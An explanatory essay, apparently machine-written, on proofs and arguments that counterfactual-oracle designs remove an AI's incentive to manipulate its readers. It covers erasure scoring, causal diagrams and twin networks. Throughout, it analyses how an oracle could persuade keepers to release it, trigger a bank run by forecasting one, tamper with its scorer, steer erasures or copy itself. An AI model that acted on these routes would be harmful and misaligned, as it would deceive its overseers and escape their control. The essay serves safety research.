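# Safety guarantees for AI systems that answer counterfactual questions

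## Question-answering AI and what a safety guarantee for it would say

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It returns a text or a number, and people decide what to do next. Its makers would benefit from a very capable system, perhaps one more capable than they are, without giving it any means of acting on its own. A counterfactual oracle is a later variant that computes, or is scored on, what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. Its designers hope this removes any reason for the system to manipulate the reader. Researchers have offered safety arguments, some of them with proofs, for several such designs. These arguments differ considerably in their conclusions and assumptions, and readers can easily mistake a proof of one safety claim for a proof of another.

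The name "Oracle AI" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed the available methods of control and concluded that an AI limited to answering questions might be safer than an unrestricted one, but remains potentially dangerous. A companion paper by Armstrong, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on goals of their own. Armstrong favours oracles partly because people could agree on one. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI, but all of them would accept the same description of a safe oracle, a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. The argument is fair as far as staying in the box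 is concerned, but "accurately" is ambiguous, because a forecast can be accurate about the world in which people read it or the world in which they don't, and the two may differ.

An oracle can do harm even when it is confined, because its answers change what people do. Its usefulness depends on the same influence, so stronger physical confinement does not remove the risk. Armstrong's examples include an oracle that wins over its keepers by promising a world without disease, one that gives them a brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw, and one on which the economy comes to depend so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. He also cites experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in conversation with volunteers. Each volunteer stood to gain ten dollars by refusing to let him out, but he talked his way out in three of five attempts. Five conversations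 with ten dollars at stake are thin evidence about trained keepers with much more to lose, but they show that it doesn't always take superhuman skill to persuade a keeper.

Armstrong sorted the remedies into three groups. Capability control restricts the system's hardware and its output, for instance by allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Checks and balances are meant to catch misbehaviour early, for instance by testing a random sample of answers, chosen only after the system has given them. Motivational control is meant to give the system no propensity to do harm. He thought capability control was already well understood and checks were too uncertain to rely on, so he looked for progress mainly in motivational control. Counterfactual oracles are an attempt at motivational control, although one version also uses random sampling in a new way.

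### The release model

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) reduced the worry to a one-move decision problem. A human has just asked the system a question, and the system must choose one output from a list o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. Each oᵢ ends the problem with some reward. The output e is a message that would eventually lead its readers to release the system, and by stipulation release earns strictly more reward than any other outcome. So R(e) > R(oᵢ) for every i, and a system that maximises reward outputs e.

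This derivation does not depend on the question, so e ranks highest whether someone asks about a share price or a cancer drug. A larger bonus for correct answers does not change this as long as release still brings a larger reward.

With a derivation this short, everything depends on the premises. There are four: some output would bring about release, the system can find that output, release pays more than any answer, and the system maximises its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not claim that all four hold of any actual machine. They point out that nobody knows how powerful such systems could become or how easily people give way to manipulation, and they choose to assume the worst, on the ground that a design which is safe in the hardest case is safe in the easy ones too. (They do see a very weak form of the problem already, in news aggregators that feed their users whatever confirms the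 users' views.)

This method is sound, but only where the release model is actually pessimistic. The model assumes the worst about the system's ability, but it optimistically assumes that the system's goal is to maximise exactly the reward its designers wrote down. A trained system might have learned to pursue something else, and the model does not account for that possibility.

Release is the most dramatic case, but the same reasoning covers any answer that gets a higher reward because of what its readers do, such as a forecast that comes true because people believed it.

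### Three questions in one phrase

A counterfactual oracle answers "as if nobody would read the answer". This phrase could mean three things, and the answer can differ for each. Telling them apart requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that each give one variable's value in terms of its causes and chance. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) writes the general equation as Vⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Uⱼ), where PAⱼ is the direct causes of Vⱼ and Uⱼ is the influences from outside the model.

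The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. To add chance to the example, suppose the gas is always connected and the owner always presses the igniter. He cooks on nine evenings out of ten, with the knob on high and meat on the grill. On the tenth, he burns the grill clean, with the knob on low and the meat still in the refrigerator. What is the probability that the meat ends up rare, given a low flame?

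A conditional question is about what follows if we observe X. For example, a neighbour looks over the fence and sees a low flame on the grill. Low flames occur only on cleaning evenings, when there is no meat on the grill, so the probability of rare meat given this observation is 0. This is ordinary conditional probability, Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B), which is the share of cases where B holds that also have A.

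An interventional question is about what follows if we set X. An intervention, written do(X = x), fixes a variable by outside action and overrides its usual causes. To set the flame, the encyclopedia suggests pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. In the model, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leave every other equation alone. If someone does this on a random evening, the low flame no longer indicates what kind of evening it is. Any meat on the grill comes out rare, so the probability of rare meat is 0.9, the same as the probability that there is meat on the grill.

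A structural counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in the same case had X been different. For example, suppose the flame was high tonight and the meat came out well done. Would it have been rare had the flame been low? Since the meat came out well done, the owner must have been cooking. If we keep that fact and set Flame = 1 for a low flame, the last equation gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the meat would have been rare with probability 1.

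*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the counterfactual procedure the same way, as conditioning followed by intervening, and notes that each kind of question requires more knowledge than the one before. A conditional question needs only correlations, an interventional question needs the direction of the causal arrows, and a counterfactual question typically needs the equations themselves. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, interventional questions are usually about the future, while counterfactual ones are about something that has already happened. By that standard the label "counterfactual oracle" is a little loose, since someone who asks for next month's price assuming nobody reads the forecast is asking about the future.

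For an oracle, X is typically "nobody reads this answer", and the difference between observing X and setting it also matters here. Suppose investors tend to ignore forecasts in quiet weeks. An unread forecast is then evidence of a quiet week, so a system that answers the conditional question will predict a calm market. A system that answers the interventional question will not, because an outside decision to withhold the forecast is not evidence about the market.

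### Scores, episodes and posteriors

Designers can reward an oracle for its predictions using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the oracle its highest expected score when it reports what it believes. If the oracle reports a number o as its prediction of an unknown number F, the expected score is highest at o = E(F), the expected value of F. A common example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If a price will be either 10 or 20 with equal chance, a report of 15 has an expected score of −25, while a report of 20 has an expected score of −50.

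Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for many such rules. For any strictly convex, differentiable function g, let the score be S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). The expected score is then the height, at E(F), of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when o = E(F). Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule plus an F² term, which the report cannot alter as long as F does not depend on o. The whole argument relies on that assumption. Once people read the report and act on it, F may shift with o, and the report with the best expected score may no longer be the honest one.

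The period over which reward counts matters as much as the reward formula. An episode is the span of time in which one answer can earn reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if reward from later questions counted too, a system might earn the most by giving a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous in combination.

Some designs do not use rewards for outcomes and aim instead for a Bayesian posterior, which is the probabilities that result from updating a prior on a fixed body of data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write it as Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ), where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ the data. The neighbour at the fence made a simple update of this kind. He began with a 90% probability that the owner was cooking and lowered it to zero when he saw the low flame. The prior and the data fully determine the posterior,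 so there is no room for a preference about what the reader does next. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

There are three main families of design. The first stages the counterfactual by hiding a few randomly chosen answers from everybody and rewarding the system only for those. The second computes the counterfactual by setting "nobody reads this" inside a causal model and working out what follows. The third trains a predictor towards a Bayesian posterior and keeps the consequences of its answers out of the training signal. Its chief example is the Scientist AI Predictor from LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation. In terms of the release model, the first two families keep the reward-maximiser but remove what it would gain from e, while LawZero's researchers reject the premise that the system must be such a maximiser.

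### What a proof might conclude

A guarantee for an oracle can be that the system has no incentive to manipulate its readers, that harm is improbable, or that the answer is true. People tend to use "safe" for all three without distinguishing them, but none of them implies the others.

An oracle with no incentive to manipulate people can still cause harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider one that its operators always switch off before anyone sees the answer. It has no incentive to manipulate, but it also has no incentive to answer correctly, so its output is worthless and can do a lot of damage if somebody trusts it. An honest and correct answer can also do damage if it tells a malicious reader how to make a weapon. And when a question has several true answers, requiring a true one does not determine which the system gives or how that choice affects the reader.

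Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if it would carry more than a chosen level of risk of a specified harm even behind a guardrail, a check that withholds an answer when releasing it is predicted to raise the risk of that harm too much. They exclude harm from honest mistakes and from deliberate misuse. They also measure risk by the posterior Pₙ, so the bound does not reflect hazards that the data do not reveal. The bound does not cover the predictor's accuracy, which they argue for separately.

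Hardly anyone proves that a system's answers will be true. A proper scoring rule gives the system an incentive to report its own expectation, which may be mistaken. If the system is shown to converge to a posterior, its answers are only as good as the prior and the data. Even a perfect prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer may be wrong once somebody reads it.

All of these conclusions are conditional. Armstrong and O'Rourke's holds as long as the automatic scoring cannot be manipulated and the tasks remain episodic. Bengio and colleagues assume, among other things, that dangerous predictors are rare among those with a similar training loss and that training does not happen to favour them. Such premises differ greatly in how well they are supported. Squared error is provably a proper scoring rule, and an engineer can try to check whether an answer stayed hidden. The premise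 that training does not favour dangerous predictors is a conjecture about a process nobody yet understands well, and Bengio and colleagues argue that it is plausible. If a premise fails, the proof no longer gives any reason to think the system safe, though the system is not necessarily dangerous.

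## Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle is the same reward-maximiser as in the release model, but Armstrong and O'Rourke reward it only for a few randomly chosen answers that a machine scores and nobody sees. This gives the system an incentive to be accurate, which it would lack if its operators always switched it off first. Each occasion when an answer is hidden is called an erasure event, or E.

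### The procedure

Suppose the operators ask whether a bank will fail within the month. The quantity F is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and the system's answer o is a probability.

After the system outputs its answer o, a random device triggers an erasure with small probability ε. Usually there is no erasure, and the operators immediately shut the system down with a reward of zero, then read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees o. An automatic scorer stores it, tracks the bank through a source of information that the operators fixed in advance, and records the outcome f at the end of the month. The scorer then gives the system a reward of S(f, o), where S is a proper scoring rule, and the episode ends.

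So an episode with readers lasts a few moments, while an erased one lasts the whole month. The system commits itself to o before the draw and therefore cannot prepare one answer for the scorer and a different one for the public. This is why marking the unread answers can improve the ones that people read. As a formula, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not.

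### Deriving the best answer

The expected reward for an answer o has one term for each result of the draw:

E(R | o) = ε · E[S(F, o) | E, o] + (1 − ε) · 0.

The term for read answers is zero whatever the system says, even if it gives the message e that would persuade its readers to release it, so only the erased case affects which answer is best. If the draw does not depend on the answer, ε is a constant. If nobody reads an erased answer, o cannot influence F, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o. Proper scoring relies on this independence. With it, the expected score is highest only at o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

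Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove a more general result in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. They call an event unriggable if its probability stays the same whatever policy the agent follows. If an agent gets a fixed reward c when an unriggable event Z happens and some other reward R when it doesn't, the agent will behave exactly like an R-maximiser that is certain Z will never happen. This is because the expected reward of any policy is c · P(Z) + P(not Z) · V, where V is the expected R given that Z does not happen, and the policy can change only V. For the oracle, Z is the event that somebody reads the answer, and c is zero.

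They illustrate this with a coin toss. Someone certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds, and so will someone whose payoff is already fixed if the coin lands heads, because the bet can't affect what they get in that case. The person with the fixed payoff holds no false belief about the coin. Likewise, a counterfactual oracle may know that people read 99 of every 100 answers. This is a strength of the design, because a scheme that depended on deceiving the system would fail as soon as a capable system worked out the truth.

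### What the random draw contributes

E(F | E) is a conditional expectation, and conditioning on "nobody reads this" can mislead, as the forecasts that investors ignored in quiet weeks did. The random draw removes the problem. Write the outcome as F = f(U, A), where A is whatever people get to read and U is everything else that bears on the bank. In an erased episode A is empty, so

E(F | E) = E[f(U, empty) | E].

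If the draw is independent of U, learning that an erasure happened reveals nothing about U, and the condition can go:

E[f(U, empty) | E] = E[f(U, empty)] = E(F | do(A = empty)).

The last expression is the interventional quantity. A randomised medical trial works for the same reason. A coin toss assigns the drug, so the treated patients differ systematically from the rest only in their treatment.

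For example, suppose half of all months are calm, with a 10% chance of failure if nobody reads a forecast, and half are troubled, with a 50% chance. If erasures are random, they are equally likely in both kinds of month, so E(F | E) is 0.3. If the operators instead erase answers only in calm months, when they can do without them, E(F | E) is 0.1, and an oracle that cannot tell which kind of month it is will report 0.1 every time. It will get the best possible score, but its readers will badly underestimate the danger.

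The equality also requires that erasing an answer do nothing except hide it. If the operators alert the bank's regulator whenever a forecast is erased, the system will predict what happens when the regulator has been alerted.

Choosing training cases at random can also help keep them similar to the cases the system handles in use. A commenter in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who compared this kind of scheme with ordinary training on a fixed set of data. Fixed data go out of date and contain accidental patterns that later cases do not share. If any current case may be chosen for training, and the choice is made only after the system has acted, the training cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. Christiano adds the condition that the learner cannot predict the choice. His guarantee covers only the cases as the system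 receives them. What happens after the answer still differs, because people read most answers but none of those used for training.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank has a 0.3 chance of failing when nobody reads the forecast, and each answer has a 1% chance of being erased. The score is S = 1 − (F − o)², which ranges from 0 to 1. The variance of F is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the expected score of an erased answer is 1 − 0.21 − (o − 0.3)² = 0.79 − (o − 0.3)². Suppose also that publishing a forecast of certain failure would cause a run that makes the bank fail, while publishing any other forecast would not change its chance of failure.

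| Answer | Expected score if erased | Expected reward at a 1% erasure rate | Expected score if people read every answer and the scorer marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.79 | 0.0079 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 (false) | 0.54 | 0.0054 | 0.54 |
| 1 (manipulative) | 0.30 | 0.0030 | 1.00 |

The best policy under ordinary scoring is to announce the collapse and so cause it. The same announcement comes last under erasure scoring, because no depositors hear it in the episodes that count. A plea for release does even worse. It gets no reward when people read it, and when they don't, a scorer that expects a probability can give it the minimum score of 0. But if the output had room for words that the scorer ignored, a plea attached to the number 0.3 would receive the same 0.0079 as the number alone, so the reward would give the system no reason to add the plea or leave it out.

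The honest answer is also the useful one if the operators want to prevent the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which moves the erasures into a model that the system uses for planning, notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out to be self-negating. If regulators read "0.3" and rescue the bank, the rescue does not lower the oracle's score, because the scorer marks only forecasts that the regulators never saw.

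The reward can also make the system choose which outcome to forecast. Suppose the bank may survive independently, fail or find a buyer, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if nobody reads the answer, and the operators want to know the most likely outcome and its probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke use their general formula, g(o) + (I − o)g′(o), where o is the probability the system states, I is 1 if the named outcome happens and 0 if it does not, and g is convex. Here they also require g to be increasing. The system maximizes its expected score for any outcome by stating the true probability p, which gives g(p). Since g is increasing, the system names the outcome with the largest p. With g(o) = o², the expected score is 0.36 for naming survival, 0.09 for failure and 0.01 for a buyer.

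Plain squared error would go wrong here, although it is a proper scoring rule for any single outcome. An honest report has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for survival, −0.21 for failure and −0.09 for a buyer, so the system would name the buyer, the least likely outcome. The two rules differ by an F² term, which is harmless only while the system cannot affect what F is.

### When the premises fail

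If the system can influence whether an erasure happens, then with the score in the table it would try to make one more likely. If erasure were certain, an honest system would score 0.79 instead of 0.0079, and even the manipulative answer would score 0.30. The system therefore gains far more from making an erasure more likely than from answering accurately.

Subtracting 1 from the score leaves negative squared error, −(F − o)². This doesn't change which answer is best if the system cannot influence the draw, but if it can, the incentive reverses and the system does better by avoiding erasure. The new score is never positive, so the expected reward, P(E | o) · E[S | E, o], cannot rise above zero. Any answer that rules out erasure reaches that maximum, however false it is. The honest answer has an expected score of −0.21 if erased, so at a 1% erasure rate its expected reward is −0.0021, which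 is less than the zero from avoiding erasure. This incentive is more dangerous than the original one because people read the answers that avoid erasure. Designers could try to balance the incentives with 0.21 − (F − o)², which gives the honest answer an expected reward of zero whether or not the device erases it, but they would need to know the variance of F, here 0.21, before asking the question.

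Armstrong and O'Rourke's companion paper illustrates the same failure with a robot at a concert. The robot's job is to give wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and later to serve drinks. It gains a point for serving a guest with a wristband, and loses a point for asking a guest for ID or when a human check finds that it misjudged someone. Half the guests are under age, looks are a reliable guide two times in three, and a human checks one guest in a hundred. Judging by looks earns the robot about 0.50 points per guest. Giving everybody a wristband earns 0.99, so the robot does that and serves alcohol to under-age guests. It can do this because the reward depends on wristbands, which it controls. If it earns reward only for the guests that a human checks, it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults, because it has no influence over the checks. The counterfactual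 oracle uses the same construction, with erasures in place of the human checks.

The companion paper adds that when the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the designers must build these rewards in the agent's model. Isolating the random device is therefore not quite enough, because a system that wrongly believed it could influence the device would still have a reason to try.

A predictable draw causes a milder failure. If the system can tell that people are going to read its answer, every answer earns zero, so the three rows of the table tie. The system then has no incentive to start a run on the bank, to avoid one, or to be accurate.

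An oracle that can alter the record of what happened to the bank can make the record match any answer, for an expected reward of 0.01 compared with 0.0079 for honesty. One participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* objected that the design moves the whole difficulty to the scorer. It assumes that a superintelligence cannot manipulate this machine, then concludes that there will be no manipulation. The operators also cannot check the scorer against the erased answers, since they have promised not to look at them. Another participant replied that the scorer can be very simple. For instance, it could measure the distance between the answer and a value that the system did not help produce.

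This reply is more convincing for numbers than for free text. It is hard to see how a number between 0 and 1 could subvert a subtraction, provided that the number is the system's only means of influence, as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. One entrant in *Contest* suggested asking it to predict the best posts on a research forum, with a machine-learning model judging how similar the predicted posts were to the real ones. The entrant conceded that the text might contain an attack on the judging model, in which case a cruder measure would have to replace the model.

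Scorers can also fail when nobody attacks them. An entry in the same contest proposed having an oracle predict future news articles to warn of disasters, and noted that the oracle could not predict a disaster severe enough to disable its own feedback. In the bank example, suppose that a third of all failures would also take down the data feed, and that the oracle earns zero when no score arrives. Then 90% of erased episodes end in a score, and 20% of all erased episodes are failures that end in a score, so the best answer is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, instead of 0.3. The oracle understates the risk by leaving out the worst cases, even though it has no motive to deceive.

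In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, a reader raised a worry. An oracle could answer every question with the same manipulative message, knowing that somebody would eventually read it and the oracle would then collect the maximum reward. Armstrong answered that if anyone is going to read the message, the episode ends before they do, so the oracle has no reward left to collect. Asked whether this assumed a well-behaved AI, he replied that the designers give the oracle its reward, so in theory they can limit that reward to one episode and train the oracle in the same way.

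The reply is correct about the reward formula, but the numbers leave very little room for error. In the bank example, the manipulative answer lowers the system's expected reward by 0.0049. If reading that answer led to any later benefit that the system counted, the system would receive it in 99% of episodes. A benefit of 0.005 would outweigh the loss, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1. At a 10% erasure rate, the threshold would be about 0.054. Rare erasures make the oracle more convenient because few questions go unanswered, but they also shrink the penalty for dishonesty relative to whatever the system might gain in the other episodes.

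Turning the machine off does not enforce this premise by itself. What matters is that the system places no value on anything after the shutdown, since one with a stake in later events could still profit from an answer that people read once it was off. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* pointed out that it might copy itself elsewhere in the moments when it is running. Another suggested that a clever system would expect a near-identical successor to face a similar question and might want that successor to succeed. Neither motive exists in a system that cares only about its reward in the present episode and only about what its own answer causes. (Several oracles running at once raise further difficulties.)

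The safety guarantee assumes that erased answers stay hidden, but one may leak, perhaps through a technician who reads the log. A leak matters because it lets F respond to o in a rewarded episode. Let λ be the probability that an erased forecast of certain failure leaks and starts the run. The forecast's expected score is 0.3 + 0.7λ, which exceeds the honest 0.79 only if λ is above 0.7. This premise tolerates much larger violations than the one about later reward, because a leak affects only the rare erased episodes, where an inaccurate answer already loses a good deal of score, while a reward for being read applies in nearly all episodes. A lower leak probability would be enough to favor a dishonest answer that was almost as accurate as the honest one and far more influential once it leaked.

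Finally, the derivation assumes a system that maximises exactly I_E · S(F, o). It does not establish whether training would produce such a system. The threshold of 0.005 means that the match must be very close. If the system's objective also included a bonus for attention worth half a percent of a perfect score, that would be enough to make the manipulative answer the better one.

A system that is still learning is not a maximiser, so the erasure rate affects it differently. One participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that with rare erasures the oracle would learn very slowly and might hit on a dangerous message while trying answers at random. The zero rewards from read episodes might also teach it the wrong thing, because accurate answers would usually earn nothing. Another participant proposed skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer, and the critic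 agreed that this would solve the problem of zero rewards. A third thought the system had only an infinitesimal chance of stumbling on a message that persuades readers to release it, since the reward gives it no incentive to find one. That seems right for long, carefully crafted messages, but it is less reassuring in the bank example, where a badly trained oracle could start a run by outputting "1" by accident.

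### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the learning part of the design on 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits range from 25 for the first company to 0 for the last. When people do see it, investors and customers react, and the company makes 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicted. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people see a prediction of 6, it makes 7.8.

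The oracle was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. It took a list of 26 numbers, all zero except for a one that marked the company in question, and predicted that company's profit. It learned only from erased episodes. As training went on, its mean squared error fell to zero on those episodes but not on the answers that people read.

Even a perfect counterfactual oracle can be wrong about the answers people read, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read them. If a company's unread profit is p, the oracle predicts p, but the company makes 0.7p + 0.6p = 1.3p once people have read the prediction. The prediction is therefore too low by 0.3p, a squared error of 0.09p². The squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 25 average 212.5, so if the questions cover the companies equally, the mean squared error settles at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. Its square root, about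 4.4, is the typical error, compared with an average unread profit of 12.5. The prediction for the last company is exactly right, while the first company makes 32.5 against a prediction of 25.

Training only on erased answers did produce the unread value, and the experiment gives a concrete case in which that value is a poor forecast of what readers will go on to see. The experiment is very weak evidence for safety, because the network would not have manipulated anybody under ordinary scoring either, at least not by planning to. It had to learn 26 fixed numbers, with no chance involved, from data in which its own predictions never affected anything. It could not represent how investors react, had no message that could have won its release, and had no access to the draw or the scorer. A test of the incentive argument would need a system that can work out how its readers will respond, in a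 setting where some answer scores higher when they read it. The test would compare what that system does with and without erasure scoring.

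## Computing the unread world inside a causal model

Erasing answers means that people sometimes ask a question and get no answer. A designer with a good enough causal model could avoid this by computing what would happen if nobody read the answer, and choosing the answer that best fits that result. Whether this removes the incentive to manipulate depends on how the answer, the world and the reward are connected, and researchers have a standard way of diagramming these connections.

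### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is the graph of a causal model with special nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) draws decisions as squares, rewards as diamonds and all other nodes, called chance nodes, as circles. An arrow from X to Y means that an outside change to X could change Y. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. Every node except the decision has an equation. The agent supplies the decision's equation, called its policy, and the analysis assumes that it picks a policy with the highest expected reward.

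For an ordinary oracle, the diagram needs four nodes: the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. The reward depends on whether the answer was correct, so it has arrows from the other three. The answer also has an arrow to the world, because people read it. It can therefore affect the reward in two ways:

- Answer → Reward
- Answer → World → Reward

The system can earn reward along the direct arrow by being accurate, but also along the path through the world by manipulating events, for example by announcing a bank's collapse and so causing it. Ordinary supervised learning has no such path, since the correct labels for its training examples do not depend on the system's outputs.

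Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the erasure scheme as two diagrams, each of which breaks the path from the answer through the world to the reward. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so the diagram has no arrows into the reward. When nobody reads it, the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world.

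### The twin network

A twin network breaks the path in a single diagram by drawing the world twice. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues took the device from work by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl on counterfactual probabilities. Both copies of the world have the same equation f and the same background influences U, and they differ only in what people read:

- World = f(U, answer)
- Unread world = f(U, empty)
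- Reward = S(unread world, answer)

The answer still affects the actual world, but no arrow leads from that world to the reward. The reward depends instead on the unread world, which the answer does not affect. In the bank example, announcing certain failure would still cause a run in the actual world, but the expected scores are the same as when the answer is erased, 0.30 for the announcement and 0.79 for the honest forecast.

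The diagram doesn't show how to find out what would have happened in the unread world once people have read the answer. Suppose the operators publish every forecast, wait for the outcome, and then work backwards to what would have happened if nobody had read it. After a forecast of certain failure, the bank always fails. A scorer whose model includes the arrow from the forecast to the bank knows that this failure is no evidence about how sound the bank was, so it keeps the unread risk at 0.3 and gives the forecast an average score of 0.30. A scorer whose model lacks that arrow treats the actual failure as the unread outcome and gives the forecast a score of 1. Either scorer gives the honest forecast 0.79 on average, so leaving out that one arrow makes the manipulative answer the best one again.

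### What a missing path proves

The criterion for spotting such incentives has changed since its first version. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues defined an "intervention incentive" on a variable X as a situation in which the agent could expect more reward if it were also able to set X. A diagram allows this only if a directed path leads from X to the reward, after removing any information that cannot help the decision. (In their fitness-tracker example, an estimate of walking distance computed purely from the step count adds nothing to the step count, so its arrow into the decision goes.)

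This definition counts too many things as incentives. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that it gives a chess program an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if the program can't cause that. By the same standard, an oracle whose answer is certain to stay hidden has an incentive to make the bank fail, because it would gain from being able to decide the bank's fate. Carey and colleagues therefore asked which variables an agent would use its decision to control.

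Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive. Let R be the reward, and let R with X_d be the reward if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else went on as under the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E(R with X_d | what the agent observes) ≠ E(R | what the agent observes).

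They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a reward.

If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under d as under the actual decision, so substituting it changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the reward, the substitution may change X but not the reward. To prove the other direction, Carey and colleagues construct an example for any diagram with a path from the decision through X to the reward. Every variable along the path copies the one before it, and all the others are zero. The reward then equals the decision, which can be 0 or 1, so the agent must choose 1. Giving X the value it has under a choice of 0 would reduce the reward to 0.

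The criterion is therefore more informative when the path is missing. No equations that fit the diagram can then create the incentive, so the designers don't need to know how strongly depositors react to forecasts. If there is a path, some equations would create an incentive, but the real ones may not. In the twin network, neither copy of the world lies on a path from the answer to the reward, so the oracle has no instrumental control incentive on either copy.

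The theorem does not rule out influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues state that their definition ignores side effects, and that every optimal policy might affect X in the same way even when X has no bearing on the reward. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still choose to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. An oracle in a twin network is in Bob's position if an honest forecast of 0.3 frightens depositors. The panic doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no reason to cause or avoid it.

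A system can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) simulated recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. Ordinary training rewards a system for making its users more predictable. The researchers removed that incentive by computing the score as if users' preferences had developed under a default such as random recommendations. This is close to what a twin network does, with silence as the default. Preferences then drifted less than under ordinary training, with similar accuracy, but they still drifted. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were completely random.

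Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing a system's incentive to influence something makes the system safe only if that thing is "stable", meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling. One bad case can show that something is unstable, but they regard proving stability as an open problem. A bank is unstable in this sense if an honest forecast would cause a run by its depositors, and a counterfactual oracle would not protect it.

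Proxies raise a related difficulty. Carey and colleagues warn that if two variables tend to move together, an incentive to control one can produce the same decisions as an incentive to control the other. An analyst who checks only the second variable would find no incentive and might wrongly expect no effect.

All of this takes the diagram as given. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it derives an agent's incentives from a causal graph that somebody has to supply. Everitt, Carey and colleagues accept that the causal relationships must be known, but add that many follow directly from how the designers build the system. That is true of the arrow from the scorer to the reward, but much less true of the arrows between forecasts, depositors and banks.

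It also matters whether a diagram models the real environment or what the agent believes about it. Ward and colleagues make this distinction and tie intention to the agent's beliefs. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted but did not intend it when it happened, because in his own model the pedestrian was somebody else. Similarly, if a correct diagram has no path but the oracle believes there is one, we can infer little about the oracle's aims from the diagram.

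### Holtman's planning world

Koen Holtman, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, puts the erasures into the oracle's own calculations. Every real answer appears on a screen for people to read, but the oracle selects it by calculating which answer would score best in an imagined world where the screen stays blank.

Holtman uses two diagrams. One shows the learning world, which is the real world where the oracle operates and gathers data. Sₜ is the state of the oracle's surroundings at time t, Aₜ is the text it displays, and Oₜ is its record of observations. Each step adds an entry to this record with the new state, the previous state and the text displayed in between. The function S(s′, s, a) is the true probability that the surroundings move from state s to state s′ when the screen shows a. Nobody knows S, so a learning system ℒ uses the record o to produce an estimate, L = ℒ(o).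 Holtman calls the learning system "reasonable" if L eventually becomes a good enough approximation of S, by whatever test suits the application.

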